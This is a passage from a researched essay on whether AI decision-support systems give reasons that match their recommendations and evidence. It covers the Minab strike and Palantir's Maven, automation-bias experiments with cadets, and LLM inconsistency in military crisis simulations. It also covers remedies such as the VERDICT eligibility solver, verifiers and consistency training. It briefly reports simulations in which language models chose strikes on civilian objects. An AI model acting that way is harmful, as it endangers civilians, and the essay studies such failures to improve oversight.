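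Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that an analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database. The people who prepared the strike never received the analyst's note.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the data Maven uses or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing points to a failure of its software. One of Bloomberg's sources said that after the strike, the company gave Maven new tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for facts that would rule it out. The source said these tools had already found some anomalies. The new tools don't show that the old software malfunctioned, since it could have worked as designed and still lacked a check that its users assumed it made.

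### What the Pentagon has released

The Pentagon has published no findings that would show whether these accounts are correct. In May 2026 the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July an Associated Press article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold the report until after the November elections. The findings were still unreleased on 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

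A UN-backed fact-finding mission has already found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

### What kind of failure was it?

The two press accounts imply different remedies. If commanders saw a warning and overrode it, they already knew the evidence was old, and a clearer display would probably have changed little. If staff saw no warning and took that to mean the intelligence was current, they made an error of omission, one of the two forms of automation bias. Showing the date of the last check beside the target might then have prompted someone to look at a recent image. Both accounts could be true, each of different people.

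EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Even if it did, that would not tell us the rationale for the recommendation. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not show that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. Neither article establishes that Maven stated a reason for striking the site, or that anyone relied on one.

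Minab is a case about supporting evidence, but it fits poorly with the claim that evidence matters separately from the recommendation. If the analyst's note had reached the main database, the school would probably never have appeared on the target list. The outdated classification mattered because it helped produce the recommendation. The case can't show how commanders would have responded to the same nomination with better evidence attached.

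It does expose a limit of consistency checks. The nomination may have matched the database, in which case an auditor comparing the two would have found nothing wrong. The database did not match what was on the ground, and finding that error required a second source, such as a recent photograph or the analyst's note.

This sort of failure is older than AI. The United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because its intelligence was wrong, and three people died. According to TRT World, George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

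Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, an Arabic summary of O'Connor's article, relays a September 2026 CNN report that AI-generated intelligence led the United States to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The mistake came to light only after US forces had moved to make the ship submit to inspection, and one source said it nearly started a war. The false fact came from the AI output, but the summary does not say what the system wrote or whether it cited sources that an officer could have checked.

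### Experiments with people who receive military advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice when identifying aircraft as friendly or enemy. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly obscured picture, and could change their answer after an adviser gave its own identification. The experiment varied whether the advice was right, whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether the adviser was described as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still being in testing. The adviser gave no reasons for its identification and cited no evidence about the particular aircraft.

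Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points. Participants' background in AI made more difference. The predicted rate was 20% for those with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages understate overreliance because the total includes trials where the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate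 rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people dismiss good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. The number of trials casts doubt on this. The analysis covers the five easier trials that each cadet completed, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so the expected number of such trials is

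236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

The published analysis has 516 trials, so it seems to include those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. The civilian figures fit the same explanation, with about 1,560 trials expected and 1,592 analysed.

The cadets changed their answer more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when it was not (4.6%), while the civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). This suggests that trained readers may make better use of information about a system's reliability. But such information is a global explanation, so it can't show that a particular recommendation is wrong. The cadets were also students identifying drawings of aircraft, with no command responsibility and no lives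 at stake.

### Experiments with the models alone

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) tested whether models give the same recommendations when asked again. They gave five models a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked each to advise the US president in its own words. For each simulation, they sampled 20 responses to the same prompt at a temperature of 1. They compared all 190 pairs of responses with BERTScore, which measures how closely the words in two texts match in meaning and is close to 1 when they do. The inconsistency score is 1 minus the average BERTScore.

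To interpret the result, the researchers altered answers to general-knowledge questions and measured the inconsistency. Substituting synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two texts differed in meaning.

All five models had inconsistency scores well above those for answers that differ only in wording. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduced the inconsistency in the OpenAI models but did not remove it. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also produced different advice, even at a temperature of zero, so two staff officers who typed the same question in different words could have received different plans.

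The score probably exaggerates how far the plans conflicted. The researchers print two GPT-4 responses that scored 0.73, as high as the most inconsistent set in the study. Both advise the president to involve the United Nations, open talks with the other country and strengthen the same naval task force. One plan includes withdrawing a damaged destroyer and the other includes spending $200 million on automated defences, but an officer could carry out most of both plans together. Comparing whole texts seems to inflate the disagreement here, although it hid disagreement in an earlier example.

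The study kept the scenario fixed and measured variation in the recommendation. It did not score reasons separately, and nobody acted on the advice. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

Drinkall varied the model and the region of the conflict instead. In 90 simulated crises, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose actions for opposing countries, and all three sometimes attacked civilian objects. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. The choice of model greatly affected the recommendation, but the study did not test whether different reasons would have changed a commander's likelihood of approving those strikes.

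One study compared answers with and without a stated rationale, but only for language models. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an offline assistant for the Brazilian Air Force that retrieves passages from military manuals, including one that analysts use to identify radars and other electronic targets in reconnaissance images. The researchers gave a ten-question test on this subject to four experienced analysts and, separately, to three language models. The models took it twice, once justifying each answer in two to four lines and once giving only the answer.

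| Model | Score with justification | Score without | Time with justification | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 8/10 | 8/10 | 20.3 min | 7.1 min |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 8/10 | 8/10 | 38.0 min | 23.7 min |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 5/10 | 7/10 | 7.4 min | 0.5 min |

Three of the analysts scored 10 and the fourth scored 8. They took 26.5 minutes on average, which Dantas and colleagues contrast with Qwen's 7.1 minutes. But Qwen was that fast only when it gave no reasons. When it gave reasons, which the researchers consider essential for auditing, it took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst.

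The researchers suggest that writing a justification led Llama into errors, since an early mistake in the text could bias the final answer. A difference of two questions out of ten is too small to establish this, and the temperature also changed between the two versions. The evidence for the delay is stronger, but the delay depends on the hardware, and the laptop used had too little graphics memory for the two larger models. The analysts did not use the assistant, so the trial can't show whether its justifications would have helped them. A test in which they write reports with its help is planned but has not yet taken place.

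### What governments and the Red Cross ask for

Official statements call for people to understand these systems but rarely specify what reasons a commander should see for a particular target. The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. One of them, traceability, calls for auditable methods, data sources and documentation, and for staff with an appropriate understanding of the technology. That would help an investigator reconstruct how a system works, but it doesn't guarantee that an officer will see when a building was last checked.

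The International Committee of the Red Cross has been more explicit about explanation, though mainly for autonomous weapons. In 2021 it called for a ban on such weapons if people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. Where AI only advises, the committee wants militaries to preserve human judgement in decisions that endanger lives.

Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a US-led political declaration on military AI by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote its training provision, which states that personnel who use these systems or approve their use should understand the systems' limits well enough to reduce automation bias. Their own results give some support to training. They also cite research finding that the best designs make users verify an output themselves, and that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

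Better checks on AI should not lead officers to dismiss it. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

### How much can anyone read under time pressure?

Many people doubt that officers have time to read reasons. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence on a target. Joseph Chapa, an ethics researcher cited by Wattan News Agency, points out that these systems are meant to speed up decisions, but that checking their output requires slowing down.

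The time needed to read rationales is a strong objection to long ones, but a weaker objection to short ones. Kahn and colleagues report that one US Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people the work that took a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. Suppose 20 people must review 1,000 targets, roughly the number that US forces struck in the first 24 hours in Iran. If each target has a summary that takes two minutes to read, the reading takes about 33 hours in total, or 1 hour 40 minutes per person. Spending half an hour comparing each site with recent images would add 500 hours, or 25 hours per person.

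These invented times illustrate that checking takes far longer than reading. A system could save much of that time by flagging targets with old or conflicting evidence and directing reviewers to them. If it flagged 100 of the 1,000, examining those would take each person two and a half hours. The saving depends on the flags being right, and a site with a missing note, like the one in Minab, might not be flagged.

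Flags also have no effect if commanders set them aside to save time, as CNN's sources say happened. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors. He thinks the most important step is checking the results afterwards, and says militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm.

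### What carries over from medicine

None of these military experiments held a recommendation fixed and changed the reasons or evidence given for it. The medical experiments come closer to that design, but their results apply better to some military jobs than to others.

Like a radiologist, an analyst who studies satellite images can compare the system's claims with the picture. Doctors benefited from a written explanation when it came with an accurate heat map, and marking the supposed military features on a current image might help an analyst in the same way. A commander who approves a list of targets is more like the ward doctor who reads a false respiratory rate in a note, except that the doctor can count the patient's breaths. Results from people who had the evidence in front of them probably overestimate how well a commander could catch an error.

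The sizes of the medical effects do not carry over to military decisions. The doctors in the X-ray experiment worked alone, knew they were in a study, and saw advice that was wrong 30% of the time. Several people may handle a military target in turn, and each may assume another has checked it. An enemy may also disguise a military site or plant false information, so a rationale can match every available source and still be wrong.

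A direct test would show trained officers the same building, nominated as a target, with different evidence: a current photograph, a ten-year-old classification with its date, or the same classification without the date. Some officers would instead see the building with a recommendation not to strike. Researchers could then compare how much the evidence and the recommendation each changed the share of officers who approved the strike and the share who asked for another check first.

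## How can a system keep its decision, reasons and evidence in agreement?

An officer who sees an old classification without its date can't tell that someone assumed it was still true. A system could avoid this by labelling every fact as observed or assumed before making a decision. Other remedies include checking the output afterwards or training the model to answer more consistently.

Each remedy secures only some of the four kinds of agreement that a rationale needs.

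| Remedy | Agreement with the recommendation | Agreement with the record | Agreement with what determined the output | Agreement across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deriving the decision with a solver | Yes | Only if the translation is right | Yes, after translation | Yes, after translation |
| Separate verdicts or grades | Flags many conflicts | Flags many errors | No | No |
| Checking citations | No | Confirms the source and quotation | No | No |
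| Comparing repeated runs | No | Exposes some contradictions | No | Measures it |
| Training for consistent answers | No | No | No | Improves it |

### Deriving a decision with a solver

The VERDICT system decides whether patients qualify for clinical trials. Researchers at Stanford and three other institutions presented it in September 2026 in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*. It uses language models to read the text, but not to make the decision.

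Suppose a trial of a diabetes drug accepts people aged 18 to 75 with an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of at least 7.5% and an eGFR (a measure of kidney function) of at least 45. It excludes anyone who has had pancreatitis or takes insulin. A 62-year-old man applies. Language models first turn the trial's written criteria into conditions that a program can check, then search his medical record for evidence about each one.

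| Condition | What the record contains | Value used | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18 to 75 | 62 | 62 | Observed |
| HbA1c at least 7.5% | 8.4% | 8.4% | Observed |
| eGFR at least 45 | 38 | 38 | Observed |
| No past pancreatitis | Nothing | None | Assumed |
| No insulin treatment | Nothing | Unknown | Unresolved |

The last two rows differ because of the hospital's policy on missing information. In this example, the policy treats a past illness as absent if the record does not mention it, but has no rule for current medication.

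Next, the trial's requirements and the man's values go into a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true together. It can give an unresolved condition whichever value helps the applicant, so the missing information about insulin does not count against him. But his 38 is below the required 45, so he is ineligible whatever the missing information is.

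A second computation keeps the trial's requirements fixed and finds the fewest changes to the facts about the man that would satisfy them. Changing his eGFR alone is enough, so VERDICT reports it as the pivotal condition. A language model then writes the explanation, which gives both his result and the required level of 45.

If his HbA1c were also too low, the computation would return both facts. Its answer therefore has recourse validity, unlike the loan notice that named only the debt ratio. However, the computation counts changes without considering how hard they are to make. It would correctly tell an 80-year-old applicant that his age was decisive, even though he can't change it.

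If a later test puts the man's eGFR at 52, he becomes eligible, and VERDICT lists "no insulin treatment" as an assumption that someone still has to confirm. It also searches for the smallest change that would make him ineligible again. Failing any one of the five requirements would do that, so the solver returns one of five equally small changes. A doctor should not assume it is the only one that could make him ineligible.

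### The pivotal flip rate

If a system calls the man's eGFR decisive, changing it to 52 should change the decision. The pivotal flip rate is the share of cases that pass this test:

Pivotal flip rate = (1/n) × Σ 1[dⱼ ≠ d′ⱼ]

Here n is the number of cases tested, dⱼ is the original decision in case j, and d′ⱼ is the decision after someone changes the conditions that the system labelled decisive.

VERDICT necessarily scores 100% if the change is made directly in the formal conditions, because the solver derives the decision and the pivotal conditions from the same formulas. In a harder test, a language model rewrote the text of the patient's record for each refusal to remove the stated obstacle. A second model discarded rewrites that missed the obstacle, added a new one or made no clinical sense. VERDICT then read the new record from scratch.

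They compared VERDICT with systems in which a language model itself makes the decision. LLMMatch, their own baseline, uses a single prompt, while TrialGPT and ZSPM come from earlier research. The last column gives each rate after adjusting for a clinician's review of some of the rewrites.

| System | Flip rate | Adjusted rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 84.3% | 80.9% (56–95%) |
| Criterion-by-criterion reasoning, GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 72.7% (65–82%) |
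| TrialGPT | 61.1% | 55.3% (41–61%) |
| Criterion-by-criterion reasoning, GPT-5 | 59.5% | 67.3% (56–84%) |
| LLMMatch, asked to list the changes needed | 57.7% | 55.8% (44–67%) |
| LLMMatch | 48.9% | 51.4% (40–68%) |
| ZSPM | 26.6% | 24.1% (17–30%) |

VERDICT clearly does better on the unadjusted rates, but the adjusted rates are less certain. The clinician judged only seven of the 15 rewrites for VERDICT valid, compared with 86 of 103 for the other systems. VERDICT's adjusted rate therefore depends on very few valid cases, and its interval overlaps those of both criterion-by-criterion systems. The test also covered only refusals, so it does not show whether a system would change an acceptance to a refusal when it should.

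Asking LLMMatch to list the changes that would make the patient eligible raised its flip rate by only nine points, so prompting for decisive reasons does not reliably produce them.

VERDICT's decisions were only slightly more accurate than those of the best baseline. With GPT-4.1, it matched the reference decision in 90.2% of 552 patient-trial pairs, compared with 87.9% for LLMMatch, although their flip rates differed by 35 points. On a second set of 363 pairs, VERDICT with GPT-5-mini had an F1 score of 0.83, against 0.78 for the best baseline. F1 penalises both missing eligible patients and accepting ineligible ones, and a perfect score is 1. Another system that used a solver scored only 0.70, so adding a solver does not guarantee better decisions.

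A panel of five GPT-5 judges made the reference decisions for the larger set. Both sets used synthetic patient records, and those in the larger set had a median length of 70 words, far shorter than a hospital chart.

A clinician who didn't know which system had produced each rationale also preferred VERDICT's to ZSPM's in 13 of 16 comparisons and called the other three ties. In the comparisons with LLMMatch, the clinician preferred VERDICT's rationale in 11, preferred LLMMatch's in three and called two ties. The largest gap between VERDICT and ZSPM was in identifying missing information and facts that could change the decision, where VERDICT averaged 5.0 out of 5 and ZSPM 3.1. The reviewing clinicians were co-authors of the study.

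### Errors before and after the solver

The guarantee covers only the formal version of a case. Suppose the language model translates "aged 18 to 75" as "at least 18". The solver would then accept a 79-year-old who meets the other requirements. The derivation would be valid, every run on those formulas would give the same answer, and the reasons would accurately describe how the solver reached it. Only someone who compared the formal condition with the trial's text would find the mistake.

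The researchers found incomplete ranges of this kind in at least four of 40 trials. In a separate count, a language model checked 348 criteria and rated 94.3% fully correct. The most common errors were in how conditions were combined and where a "not" applied. If errors were independent, a trial with nine criteria would have a 59% chance of a fully correct translation (0.943⁹). However, most errors do not matter for a particular patient, and translation changed only ten of the 363 decisions in the second set.

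Missing information was a bigger problem, accounting for 31 of VERDICT's 59 disagreements with the reference decisions in that set. In one example from the larger set, VERDICT classified a 65-year-old man with a suspected blood clot in the lung as eligible based on his age alone, and left 12 items to confirm at a visit. ZSPM classified him as ineligible because those items were missing from his record. "Eligible" here means only that nothing in the record rules him out. How a system treats missing information also affects who gets into trials, because a strict policy would exclude more patients with sparse records.

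The written explanation can lose distinctions that the formal version keeps. In another example, about a boy with symptoms of sleep apnoea, VERDICT's text lists one requirement as met: a stable medical history with no relevant change of medication. Three other systems found no such information in his record, and the same text later lists his medication history as something to confirm.

The researchers warn that a formal derivation may make reviewers check the underlying evidence less carefully. Their comparison with ZSPM gives some reason for concern, because in the four cases where ZSPM matched the reference decision and VERDICT did not, the clinician still preferred VERDICT's rationale in three and called the fourth a tie.

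VERDICT requires a modest amount of computation. It makes about three language-model calls per case, and a fourth in roughly a quarter of cases, while the baselines make one or two. The solver takes milliseconds. Writing and checking the formal rules is a greater burden. The researchers could use only 363 of 1,000 sampled pairs, because the trials in the other pairs had no formal version.

The approach suits loan and benefit rules better than diagnosis, where no agreed list of criteria settles most cases. It also cannot correct errors in its sources. A solver given the old classification of the Minab school would mark it as observed and derive logically valid conclusions from it.

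### Separate verdicts on the answer and the reasons

When nobody can write the rules as formulas, a developer can still ask for separate judgements of the answer and its rationale. Zhang and Wu tested a verifier that originally combined the two in one verdict. On the 100 HotpotQA questions, they replaced that verdict with three fields, which recorded whether the evidence supported the answer, whether the rationale was faithful to the evidence, and whether the whole output was supported.

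| Rationale | Answer supported | Rationale faithful | Whole output supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original or reworded | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fact swapped | 90% | 12% | 12% |
| Points to another answer | 84% | 11% | 9% |

The verifier could usually judge an answer separately from its rationale once it had a field for each. When it gave only a single verdict, it accepted 131 outputs with corrupted rationales and rejected 43 with correct answers. With the new fields, it marked 109 of those 131 rationales as unfaithful and 26 of those 43 answers as supported.

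Separate fields let the next program or person respond to the actual problem. If the chart supports admitting the pneumonia patient but the rationale gives a false respiratory rate, the hospital can keep the decision and correct the rate before the rationale reaches the ward. If the rationale is accurate but the chart does not support admission, someone should reconsider the decision.

The extra fields add almost no overhead, because the verifier fills them in during the same call. But the results come from one model and 100 general-knowledge questions, and about one in nine corrupted rationales still passed. A rationale could also pass by agreeing with the evidence while omitting the nurse's remark that determined the recommendation.

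### Grades and citation checks

Hospitals that compare systems can grade the same judgements separately. In *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe MedGuard, a model that labels medical AI responses "Safe" or "Unsafe" and gives a reason for each label. To evaluate a specialist model trained for the project, they had three other language models grade its reasons on three points: whether the reason logically supports the label (consistency), whether it represents the reviewed response correctly (grounding), and whether it avoids inventing claims about that response.

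The published score then combines these grades, giving consistency half the weight. A reason that fitted its label perfectly could still score 0.5 out of 1 even if it misrepresented the response and invented claims about it. The best average was 0.847, but readers cannot tell from that figure where the model lost marks. A hospital that wants to know whether its problem is bad logic or false facts should keep the grades separate.

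In another evaluation, models answered 1,706 medical questions and could search a collection of documents. A program checked whether each model had retrieved the sources it cited, and whether identifiers and quotations matched. This check takes little computation and needs no judgement. Three language models separately assessed whether each response used the evidence consistently and had enough support from it. Only one of the three had also graded the specialist's reasons.

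The largest trained model passed the citation check every time it made a claim about a source, but the judges found only 64% to 75% of its responses both consistent and sufficiently supported. Part of the gap came from the 13% to 24% of responses on which the judges could not reach a definite view. The judges also differed by about ten points on the same responses, so a hospital that relied on a single judge could get a misleading score.

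Li and colleagues describe an error that a citation check misses. A response recommended a statin to a patient with an LDL cholesterol of 195 mg/dl and cited guidance from a US expert panel. The guidance is genuine, but it excludes people with levels above 190. The drug may still be right for the patient, but the cited source does not justify it.

Grades and citation checks also can't show what determined an output. Jiang and colleagues recommend testing faithfulness with a companion experiment that changes the input, instead of scoring it from the text.

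### Comparing the facts cited in repeated runs

A hospital can run the same case several times and compare the cited facts without access to the model's internals. Five runs cost about five times as much as one, and someone has to merge different names for the same finding.

Repetition works best on errors that come and go. Suppose each run cites the false respiratory rate with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that k runs disagree about it is

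1 − qᵏ − (1 − q)ᵏ

Three runs disagree 75% of the time if q is 0.5, but only 14% of the time if q is 0.95, when even ten runs disagree just 40% of the time. Comparing runs is therefore least useful for the mistakes a system makes most reliably, and it never exposes a mistake that appears in every run.

Flagging any difference between runs can also raise too many alarms. The models that Bolla and Deb Purkayastha tested repeated so few of their cited concepts from run to run that this rule would flag nearly every case. A hospital would do better to pool the facts from all the runs and check each against the chart. That would catch a false respiratory rate even if every run cited it, but not a relevant fact that every run left out.

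### Training a model to answer consistently

Developers can also train a model to vary its answers less. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) trained a small Llama 3 model that gave investment and job recommendations. They grouped prompts that should get the same answer, such as two questions about where to study AI that differ only in whether the writer is a boy or a girl. The training method gave higher scores to answers that were informative and stable across the group, and made the model more likely to produce them. The trained model's answers varied less than the original's.

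The method needs no correct answers, so it is practical for advice on which experts disagree. However, the training cannot distinguish a good recommendation from a bad one that the model repeats. The definition of consistency is also loose. It requires equivalent prompts to produce responses with about the same amount of information, but the content can differ, so a list of engineering jobs for a man and an equally informative list of nursing jobs for a woman could count as consistent.

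Prabhune and colleagues accept that medical advice should vary with age, pregnancy or other illnesses, but want consistent answers where the differences are irrelevant, as in loan eligibility or financial disclosures. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which differences are irrelevant. The developer must also be able to retrain the model, and a hospital that rents one from a supplier usually can't.

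Developers can instead train a model to make its decision match its reasons. Li and colleagues found that their models sometimes identified the right evidence and explained it sensibly but chose the wrong label. They added a training penalty for the wrong label and tested the models on matched pairs of safe and unsafe responses. The share of pairs in which the model judged both responses correctly rose from 67.9% to 68.7% for the smallest model and from 66.8% to 67.9% for the middle one, and stayed at 78.8% for the largest. For another task, they penalised outputs that labelled a response safe while pointing to an error in it. They caution that an internally consistent output may still be medically wrong.

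Consistency training could also conceal real uncertainty. Suppose doctors disagree about whether to give the heart-failure patient a transfusion, and a model recommends it in three runs out of five. After training, it recommends a transfusion in all five. The case is no clearer, but a doctor who repeats the question no longer sees any sign of doubt.

A fixed set of labels can have a similar effect. MedGuard labels a response "Unsafe" both when it finds a violation and when missing information leaves a serious concern unresolved, so a reader must read the reason to tell which. VERDICT marks what is unknown, but must still classify the patient as eligible or ineligible. For the transfusion, a doctor would learn more from an output that gave both options and named the fact that would decide between them, such as whether the patient can tolerate the extra fluid.
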